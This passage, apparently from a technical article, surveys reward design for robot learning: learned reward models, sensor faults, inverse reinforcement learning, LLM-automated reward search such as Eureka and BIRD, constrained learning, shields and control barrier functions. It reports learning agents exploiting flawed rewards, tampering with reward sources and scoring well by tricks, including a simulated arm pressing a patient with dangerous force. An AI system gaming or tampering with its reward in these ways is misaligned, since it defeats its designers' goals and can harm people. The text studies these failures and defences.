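| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

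Each result comes from 20 trials, so the 10-point gap on the drawer is a difference of only two successes. On the toy monkey, the person's judgement led to five more successes.

### Withholding reward when the match is weak

A reward model is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and a learning robot keeps reaching new ones. Robo-Dopamine and RARM both try to detect when the model's score can't be trusted.

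Robo-Dopamine, the system from Tan and colleagues that uses progress as a shaping potential, compares the current scene with pictures of both the start and the goal. This gives two estimates of progress. In familiar situations they tend to agree, and in unfamiliar ones they often diverge. An optional check calculates the gap between the estimates, divides it by their average to get Δ, and multiplies each change in the progress score by

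w = exp(−αΔ²)

where α sets how strict the check is. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6 and Δ is 1. With α at 2, the system makes only about 14% of the usual change. If they are 0.62 and 0.58, it makes about 99%.

RARM uses a stricter rule, which either accepts a score or ignores it. Yang and colleagues, the RARM team, start with one successful demonstration and cut it into short overlapping clips. Each clip has a progress value π between 0 and 1, based on its position in the demonstration. As the robot works, a network compares its last five frames with every clip and finds the best match. The robot receives a reward of 1 if

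g ≥ δ and π > p

and 0 otherwise. Here g is the strength of the match, δ is the minimum strength required for that clip, and p is the highest progress accepted so far. The team sets δ in advance from how strongly the demonstration's own clips match one another.

Suppose a robot folding a cloth has reached progress p = 0.3. If its latest frames match a clip at 0.4 with a strength of 7, and that clip requires 6, the robot earns a reward of 1 and p rises to 0.4. If the cloth then bunches up and looks vaguely like the finished fold, the best match might be a clip at 0.9 with a strength of only 4, so the robot earns nothing and p stays at 0.4. It also earns nothing for unfolding the cloth and returning to 0.4, so it can't collect rewards by going back and forth. The shaping theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the robot loses no reward when it goes backwards.

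Yang and colleagues compared the total rewards for a failed and a successful attempt to fold cloth. They applied the rule of rewarding only new progress to every model, but only RARM had the confidence requirement.

| Reward model | Reward for failure as a share of reward for success |
|---|---|
| RARM | 50% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 84% |
| Robometer | 88% |
| RARM without the confidence requirement | About 189% |

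With the requirement, the failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one, down from almost twice as much without it. The requirement therefore reduced false rewards but did not eliminate them, though this comparison covers only one task. In other tests, setting the requirement too high also hurt learning, because the system then ignored real progress.

Both checks look for unfamiliar scenes, so they may miss a good illusion. A hand hovering in line with the object, for example, could closely match a clip of a real grasp. Robo-Dopamine is better protected because it also uses cameras on the robot's wrists, which would probably show the gap between hand and object.

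### How the four systems compare

The next table gives each team's results for its own system. The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't rank the systems.

| System | What it receives | Training data | Reported accuracy | Gain on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | Several camera views, an instruction, pictures of the start and goal | About 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video | Over 92.8% in judging progress | Near zero to 95% success in about an hour, after adapting to one demonstration |
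| RARM | Recent frames and one successful demonstration | General videos, with no robot data required | Failed fold earned half as much as a success | Picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials, against 9 with a success-only reward |
| RoboReward | Video of the whole attempt and an instruction | About 45,000 scored examples | Average error of 0.67 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 5% to 50% and 10% to 80% |
| Robometer | Video so far and an instruction | Over a million recordings, from 21 types of robot and from people | Ranking score of 0.64 | 20% to 85% and 20% to 70% |

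The teams have also tested one another's models. Liang and colleagues measured ranking scores of 0.45 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.47 and 0.50 for the two RoboReward models, all below Robometer's. However, they ran Robo-Dopamine without the goal picture it was designed to use. RoboReward's whole-number scores also produce more ties, which may have lowered its results.

In their robot experiment, RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. These false rewards caused the system to end the attempt, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake. Training with the smaller RoboReward model reached 55% success on the first task, compared with 85% for Robometer. On the second task, which had two stages, the success rate with RoboReward stayed at its starting level of 20%.

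Robometer often mistakes failure for success on precise manipulation tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, tested several progress models on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at such tasks. Robometer recognised all 30 successes but only 6 of the failures, and Robo-Dopamine recognised 29 successes and 8 failures. Their false-positive rates were 80% and 73%, before any policy had learned to exploit the models' errors.

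Li and colleagues' own competing method recognised all 60 attempts correctly. It estimates progress from recordings that people have already labelled as successes or failures, while the other models were meant to handle new tasks with few or no labelled recordings. The tasks may also explain some of the result, because a component that sits a millimetre too high can look finished on camera. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until something visibly goes wrong.

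In each of these comparisons, the testers' own method performed best. But the testers agree that current models often give failures too much reward, and they have little reason to exaggerate this about systems that share their approach. For precise assembly, a force sensor or an electrical test of the finished part would be a safer source of the final success signal, with the vision-language model used only for hints during the task.

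### Sensor faults that pay

Physical sensors can be wrong too. Random noise mostly slows learning, because the robot can't cause it. An error that depends on the robot's movements is more dangerous, since the robot can learn to produce it.

Opryshko and colleagues built a sensor fault into the reward for a simulated four-legged robot. The original reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort and contact forces. A real legged robot might estimate its speed with an accelerometer, and stamping hard can push the accelerometer beyond its range and inflate the reading. To imitate this, the team added a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the total force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units.

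At those thresholds, the bonus is about 4,000 points per step, while the speed is worth 3.5 if each unit of speed earns a point. An ordinary learner trained with the faulty reward performed worse by the original measure than one trained without the bonus. The researchers think seeking hard impacts kept the first learner from developing a stable gait.

The researchers' method for screening new experience kept performance close to that of a robot trained on the correct reward, but training took three times as long. The team wrote the fault into the simulator, so the experiment shows what such a fault could do but not how often real accelerometers cause it.

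A simpler defence is to train a reward model on early data and then stop updating it, so that later faulty readings can't affect it. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the team's seven tasks. In one of ten runs with the walking robot, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The return the model predicted rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while the robot's true performance collapsed.

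Engineers could catch many faults of this kind with a plausibility check. A walking robot has a top speed, so a reward that implies ten times that speed must be wrong. An independent sensor would also help, because the robot's stamping does not disturb a camera on the wall. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, tracked their walking robot with a motion-capture system.

*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward instead of achieving the outcome that the reward is meant to measure. The hand that hovered in front of the object exploited a fixed camera without changing it, but a robot that learned to knock the camera aside would be tampering. In a grid-based game from Opryshko and colleagues, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, until the agent presses a switch that makes rocks worth 10. The ordinary learner came to favour the switch and the rocks, although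 the designers still wanted diamonds.

A machine can tamper with its reward system only if it can reach some part of it. In a factory, that part could be a camera mount, a limit switch that detects a seated part, or a reflective marker on a workpiece. Putting these out of the arm's reach is easier than training the arm not to touch them.

### Inferring the reward from driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Imitation learning copies what a driver did in each situation, while an inferred reward can also guide the car in situations the driver never faced.

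*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced an influential method for learning from a driver's demonstrations. The designers choose measurable features, such as collisions and the time spent in each lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrations score better than the policies it has tried so far. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats both steps until the policy's average feature totals match the driver's. The policy then earns the same return as the driver under any weights, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the true ones.

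The researchers tested this in a simple motorway simulation with five driving styles. One avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, and another hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced both, because the method imitates the demonstrator whether or not the behaviour is desirable.

The main difficulty in learning a reward from behaviour is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for each second of delay and c points for each second spent within a metre of a cyclist. The driver waits 8 seconds rather than spend 2 seconds too close, so 2c is more than 8 and c is more than 4. On another day, the driver spends 2 seconds too close rather than wait 30 seconds, so c is less than 15. Any value between 4 and 15 fits both choices, but a car with c at 5 would pass close to cyclists much more readily than one with c at 14.

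Ng and Russell (2000) noted in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning also cannot detect potential-based hints, since adding them leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

People are also inconsistent. If the same driver once squeezes past to save only 5 seconds, c would have to be less than 2.5, which contradicts the first choice. Many methods therefore assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option, with probabilities like those in the preference formula. If c is 4, the formula gives the driver about a 5% chance of squeezing past to save 5 seconds. The choice then lowers the estimate of c slightly without ruling out every value. But if most drivers habitually pass too close, these methods will treat the habit as a preference.

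Incomplete demonstrations cause similar trouble for robots. Cao and colleagues inferred rewards from 50 demonstrations of simulated tasks and then corrected them with preference comparisons. Success at pressing a button levelled off at 20% when they retrained the inferred reward directly on the comparisons, but reached 100% when they left it unchanged and trained a second network to add a correction. On most of the manipulation tasks, the inferred reward was still a slightly worse starting point than a simple distance-based reward or one written by a language model, which the team attributes to demonstrations that covered too few situations.

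### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers usually have a written reward even when they don't fully trust it. *Inverse reward design*, introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) in a paper of that name, treats this reward as evidence about the goal. It assumes that designers wrote a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If w is a possible true reward and v is the reward they wrote, then

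P(v given w) is proportional to exp(β × J)

J is the return under w of the behaviour that v produces in the designers' training situations, and β measures how reliably designers choose good rewards. Applying Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the team's example, designers write a reward for a simulated robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. They forget about lava because their training maps contain none. The robot would have behaved the same way on those maps whether the reward treated lava as harmless, useful or disastrous, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one of these over another. The robot remains uncertain about lava but is fairly sure about grass.

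The robot also needs to plan cautiously. Suppose a short route across lava earns 10 points under the written reward and a detour earns 7. If crossing the lava is equally likely to add 20 points, add nothing or subtract 20, the short route still averages 10, so a robot that compares averages takes it. A robot that compares the worst cases gets −10 for the short route and 7 for the detour, so it takes the detour. In the team's simulations, robots that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while those that planned cautiously mostly avoided it.

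The same reasoning could apply to the traffic task in which average speed replaced journey time. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so both measures would remain plausible as the true goal. They give very different scores when cars wait forever on a slip road, so a cautious planner would avoid that behaviour.

Here, the range of rewards that fit the evidence shows where the robot should be careful, but it also makes the robot overly cautious. A delivery robot trained on dry pavements might not cross wet leaves, painted lines or a new kind of paving, since the written reward covers none of them. The robot must also be able to detect the difference between lava and dirt, or it will not be uncertain about how to treat lava.

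Human error limits this method too. If designers misjudged the training situations themselves, the method would treat their mistake as evidence of what they wanted. Knox and colleagues found such mistakes in rewards that favoured crashing over parking. Lowering β makes the robot rely less on the written reward, but it then needs more information from sources such as demonstrations, comparisons or a person it can ask.

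## Revising the reward by trial and error

Designers who doubt a reward usually train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then adjust the reward and train again until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had found their most recent reward this way. All eight driving research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. They started with a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a policy they liked.

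### What the tuning fits

A reward tuned this way may work only under the conditions in which it was tuned. Knox and colleagues point out that designers tune the reward with one learning algorithm, which gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others. They also suspect that designers compare candidate rewards in short training runs, then train for longer after choosing one. Longer training can undo early gains, as it did in the Riverraid experiment. Designers also test the policy in a limited set of situations, and it may later be used in others.

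Watching also catches common loopholes much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a designer watches 50 simulated drives after each revision. A loophole that appears in half of all drives will almost certainly show up, and the designer will change the reward to remove it. One that appears in one drive in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of showing up. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found no disastrous loopholes in published driving rewards. Designers had probably already removed the blatant ones, and subtle ones are harder to see.

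### Five thousand rewards for one task

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward's success depends on the learner. They used a simulated task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

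A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team allowed nine values for each number and excluded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained agents on every one with different discount factors and learning rates (the size of each correction to the value estimates). They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people.

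For each pair of conditions, the team ranked the rewards once under each condition, by how well the agents did on the true measure throughout training. The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
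| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.07, a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 only slightly more than half the time. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 attempts, agents trained on this reward spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

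Chance probably makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The team trained only ten agents per reward in each condition, and random differences between training runs lower a correlation. In the most extreme case in the algorithm comparison, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new runs with each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still very large, so the effect is real even if the first figures overstated it.

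### What experts wrote in an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to solve the same task. Each person chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true measure alone, yet 97% of participants added hints.

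The team checked each final reward by calculating its optimal policy. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. The positions changed each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who happened to see only easy layouts could have submitted a faulty reward without seeing it fail.

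One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose the food and water are nine steps apart. The agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It loses 9 points walking to the water hungry and thirsty, and earns 2.7 walking back. The whole cycle earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, and less if the agent gets thirsty again on the way back. Staying at the water earns about 0.17 per step, even if the agent is thirsty for one step in ten.

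Most participants (83%) made the mistake of choosing their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

The team also found that 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards, and whose final one worked in the easy layouts, had overfitted it. Each of the 15 had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, agents went about 28 steps per attempt without hunger under the rejected reward and 0.2 under the chosen one. But the standard was loose, because a difference of four steps out of 200 with any one algorithm was enough, and the team didn't compare the rewards using the algorithm that the participant had chosen.

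The study had no comparison group that designed rewards by another method, so it can't show that trial and error caused the mistakes. It also covers only one toy task. Still, a driving reward has far more than four terms, and there is no agreed measure of success to check them against, so designing one is probably harder.

### Learning what to want

Designers also discover what they want by watching a policy. A designer may think that a car only needs to avoid touching pedestrians, then see it pass closely behind someone, as the Tartu cars did, and realise that avoiding contact is not enough. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in such cases, provided the designers change the reward only to match their new understanding of the task. They also accept it for tuning hints.

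Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from the hints. A penalty added because the car frightened a pedestrian would belong in the true reward, while a bonus added because training was slow would be a hint. The engineers could then score every policy on the true reward. If they instead revise a single reward, they cannot compare the returns of policies trained before and after the change.

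### Handing the loop to a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the whole cycle with GPT-4, the language model from OpenAI. Their system, also called Eureka, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate rewards as short programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs, using PPO.
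3. It scores each policy with a fixed measure of the task, such as the success rate, and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. It reports to GPT-4 how that score and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 revised versions of the best reward, and the cycle repeats.

The report in step 4 can show, for example, that a term hardly changed during training and so gave the policy little to learn from. GPT-4 can then rescale the term, rewrite it or add a new one. When the team limited the report to the task score, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

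The team ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The team used PPO settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which made the comparison harder for Eureka. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards with the same measure that the team used to compare them.

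Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not capture what people want. In one test, they replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Twenty people then compared videos of the result with videos of Eureka's best runner. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. The team found its gait safer and more stable, qualities the score had left out.

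Later systems try to give the language model better information. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package. The package still reached the target, so the success rate did not reveal the problem. The paper's system, RDA, divides the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model score each step on video and explain the score. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. However, one OpenAI model guided the search and another graded how well the policies followed instructions, so the two may have missed the same faults.

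Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat revising the reward as debugging in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They found two common faults in rewards written by a language model. In "reward flooding", the agent keeps collecting bonuses without ever finishing the task. In the other, the reward program misreads information from the simulator. Their system checks for symptoms, such as a high reward with a success rate below 20%, and reports them to the model. On a task that involves finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without any hints to 97.6%.

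Much of that gain may have come from better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model the same advice at the start, the benefit of later revisions varied between models and tasks. None of the six differences they measured remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The warnings also misfired on running tasks, which reward speed and have no clear point of success.

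### Comparing the automated methods

These systems use different language models, simulators and training budgets, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at the University of Edinburgh and at Anthropic, introduces a common test called BIRD. The team rebuilt 14 published methods in one program and compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

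One run of Eureka, in which a simulated arm had to press a button, shows why it helps to try several rewards. All eight rewards in the first round passed the checks for programming errors, but the policy trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward, which included terms for reaching, centring on and pressing the button, and the language model revised it using statistics on each term.

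The six methods differ mainly in how they choose and revise candidates.

| Method | How it searches | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from each round | Task score |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards, and alters and combines them | Task score |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of earlier rewards and their revisions | Task score |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers | Task score |
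| CARD | Writes one reward per round and can reject it before training | Nothing |
| RDA | Revises the best reward, one step of the task at a time | A model's rating of videos |

The score is the success rate on some tasks and the *reference reward* on the others. The simulator's developers supplied the reference reward, and the language model never receives it.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth. Most differences among the other methods were too small to be clear. REvolve's inventors designed it for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to score, and had people compare videos. BIRD tested a version that uses the task score instead, so its results don't show how well REvolve works with human judges.

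The team also tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

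Among 30 choices, one might appear to help by chance, which makes the list less certain. But simple choices also did well when combined. Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 versions on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U. A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the task score instead of a model's rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the overall comparison, and they kept those places when the team left out the tasks used to develop them.

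More rounds of revision don't seem to bring the reward closer to the reference. The team measured the distance between the two rewards on a scale where 0 means they favour the same policies and random rewards score about 0.65. On one group of ten tasks, three of the four methods started at about 0.2. After five rounds, the distance had clearly fallen in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and had risen in ten. The policies improved anyway, which fits the finding of Booth and colleagues that a reward can suit a particular learner without being a better statement of the task. However, the reference reward is itself an imperfect statement of the task.

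### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of BIRD's authors then watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated whether each policy had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

The clearest failures involved a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, but the humanoids flailed wildly and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To find out whether learning was to blame, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the nine, so the reference reward is at fault.

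In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so adding an aim to a reward doesn't help much if a policy can violate that aim and still score well.

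Only two people rated the clips. Both were authors who knew what the study was for, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. Their ratings agreed fairly well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. The humanoid result is firmer than the lower correlation suggests, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for those tasks were the lowest possible. The humanoid tasks were also the worst case. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

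Unnatural movement isn't necessarily dangerous, and an arm that moves smoothly and naturally could still press too hard. Force is difficult to see on video, which may be why human ratings of completion matched the benchmark scores much less closely on the care tasks (a correlation of 0.36) than on simple tabletop tasks (0.78).

Replacing the score with a vision-language model's ratings does not remove the problem. For the highest-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings of completion differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. Some disagreement may be justified because the benchmark scores are imperfect, but a judge that is less reliable on good policies will struggle to choose the best one.

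Automation therefore makes it easier to find a good reward, but also easier to find one that produces a policy that scores well by a trick. Suppose one candidate reward in 100 produces such a policy, and the candidates are independent. A person who tries four rewards has about a 4% chance of finding at least one of these. An automated search has a 33% chance if it tries 40, and a 98% chance if it tries 400. If the trick scores higher than doing the task as intended, the search keeps that reward and bases the next round on it.

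A person tuning a reward by hand would probably have rejected a flailing humanoid on sight, but a program that compares only scores keeps whatever scores highest. Engineers can restore some of that protection by watching the winning policies and checking them with a measure the search did not use, such as peak contact force. BIRD inspected its clips by eye, found that some camera angles hid the outcome the vision-language model was scoring, and rendered those clips again.

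## Safety limits placed outside the reward

Better sensors, learned rewards and automated searches are all ways to improve the reward. Engineers can also assume that the reward will still contain errors and enforce safety by other means. For example, a robot arm behind a locked fence can't hit anyone on the other side, whatever reward it was trained on.

Some of these limits act only during training and shape what the policy learns. Others act on the running machine, where a *safety layer* can alter or stop the policy's actions. A training-only limit may produce a policy that usually behaves well, but it can't stop the machine when the policy outputs an unsafe action.

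### A budget for harm

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the learner a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm. It might be 1 for any attempt in which an arm presses too hard and 0 for any other. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the policy's average return, C is its average cost and d is a budget that the designers choose.

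The usual approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which trains the policy to maximise J − λ(C − d). The multiplier λ (lambda) works like a penalty weight, but the algorithm adjusts it after each round of practice. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, start from the basic rule

λ becomes max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget allows excessive force in 2% of attempts, λ is 1 and α is 5. If the arm presses too hard in 10% of attempts, λ rises to 1 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 1.4.

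A fixed penalty can leave the policy above its safety limit no matter how long it trains. Suppose a forceful way of inserting a peg has a return of 1.0 and presses too hard 10% of the time, while a gentle way has a return of 0.8 and presses too hard 1% of the time. With a fixed penalty of 1, the forceful way scores 0.90 and the gentle way 0.79, so training keeps favoring the forceful way. With the adjustable multiplier, λ starts at 1 and grows by 0.4 in every round that the arm is forceful. After four rounds λ reaches 2.6, and the gentle way scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.74.

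The designers therefore choose a tolerable rate of harm, and the algorithm finds the weight on harm relative to reward that they would otherwise have to set by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies the method to vision-language-action models, criticises fixed weights because they can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the harm limit.

The multiplier can also overshoot. In the example, the gentle arm is under budget, so λ falls by 0.05 a round until, after eight rounds, it is back to 2.2 and the arm switches back to the forceful way. Over the nine-round cycle the arm presses too hard in exactly 2% of attempts, but in one round it does so five times as often as the budget allows. Real policies usually change more gradually, but Ding and colleagues still found such swings troublesome enough to add a damping term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing.

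### A gear on a real arm

Ding and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that pushes a gear onto a shaft and turns it until the teeth engage. They trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training. The safety limit was that the contact force could exceed 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg, at most 0.2% of the time.

| Training method | Success on the real arm | Average peak force | Average time |
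|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 30% | 53.4 N | 9.1 s |
| With the force budget | 80% | 28.7 N | 11.3 s |
| With the budget and damping | About the same | 21.5 N | 9.3 s |

With the budget, the arm used less force and succeeded much more often, perhaps because a gear pushed hard at a slight angle tends to jam. Each method had 20 attempts. The forces and times come only from the successful ones, of which ordinary PPO had six.

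Even the best policy had an average peak force well above 15 newtons. This may be partly because the simulator misjudged the real contact forces. The budget also allows one measurement in 500 to exceed the limit, so an attempt can include a sharp spike and still comply. Ding and colleagues call their limits soft and plan to add a shield.

Training doesn't always keep the robot within the budget in simulation either. The team trained a four-legged robot five times with limits on its joint positions, speeds and torques. With damping, the averages over the five runs met all three limits, but two of the runs clearly broke at least one limit.

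### What an average leaves out

A budget for average cost permits individual accidents, however severe. In the gear task, a force of 16 newtons counts the same as one of 500. With a budget of one crash per million kilometres, a fleet that drove 10 million kilometres a week could crash ten times a week and stay within it. For this reason, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects such budgets where a single failure would be catastrophic.

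Setting the budget d to zero doesn't solve the problem, because C − d could then never be negative, so the multiplier would rise after every accident and never fall. A policy that can't avoid all accidents might learn to stay still, as it might under a very large crash penalty.

The average also depends on the situations in the training data. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can stay within its budget against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against new ones. The same could happen to a self-driving car taken to a city where people drive differently.

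### Shields

A *shield* is a safety layer that blocks any action after which the machine could no longer be guaranteed to avoid a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before the policy, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

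The shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose a cart moves along a row of cells towards a ledge. At each step it picks a new speed, at most one higher or lower than the last, and moves that many cells. It is travelling at speed 2 with four free cells ahead. Speeding up to 3 would keep it on the track for one more step, with one free cell left, but its next speed would have to be at least 2, so it would go over the ledge. The shield therefore blocks speed 3 but allows speed 2, because the cart can then slow to 1 and stop.

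*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which the controller can always avoid forbidden states, whatever its surroundings do. Software can find the safe states by first marking the forbidden ones, then repeatedly marking every state from which the controller can't be sure of avoiding a marked state. When there are no more states to mark, the unmarked ones are safe.

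This calculation needs a model of the machine and its surroundings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automates the work for small grid worlds, such as one with a slippery floor beside lava. It builds the model and computes the shield once, before training starts. The calculation is harder for real machines because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Oh and colleagues write that an exact calculation for such machines becomes impractical beyond six quantities, which is fewer than the eight needed to describe the positions and velocities of two cars on a flat road.

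### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids listing states. It is a formula, h, that is positive when the machine has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, is x metres away and can brake at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so a suitable function is

h = x − v²/2b

The safety layer allows an acceleration only if it satisfies

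rate of change of h ≥ −κh

where κ (kappa) is a number the designers choose. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never drops below zero. For this car, the rate of change of h is −v − va/b, where a is the acceleration. Rearranging the inequality gives

a ≤ b(κh/v − 1)

The table shows the result for a car travelling at 10 metres a second, with b at 5 metres per second squared and κ at 0.5 per second.

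| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the layer allows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | Accelerating at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | Holding speed or braking |
| 20 m | 10 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes holding the car's speed when it is 20 metres away, the layer brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, because that is the nearest acceleration it allows. A shield that intervened only at the last safe moment would let the car continue to 10 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A lower κ makes the car start slowing earlier.

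Finding h is simple for one obstacle on a straight road, but difficult for an arm with seven joints or a car among cyclists. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) adds that these functions usually assume continuous control, whereas a computer makes decisions at intervals.

### A minimum gap between cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

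D = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

The following car travels at v and the leading car at u. The rule assumes that the leading car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking expected of it. During its response time t, the following car may still accelerate at a, after which it brakes at b or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the leading car covers.

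Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of driving. If the gap becomes shorter, the car has to respond by braking.

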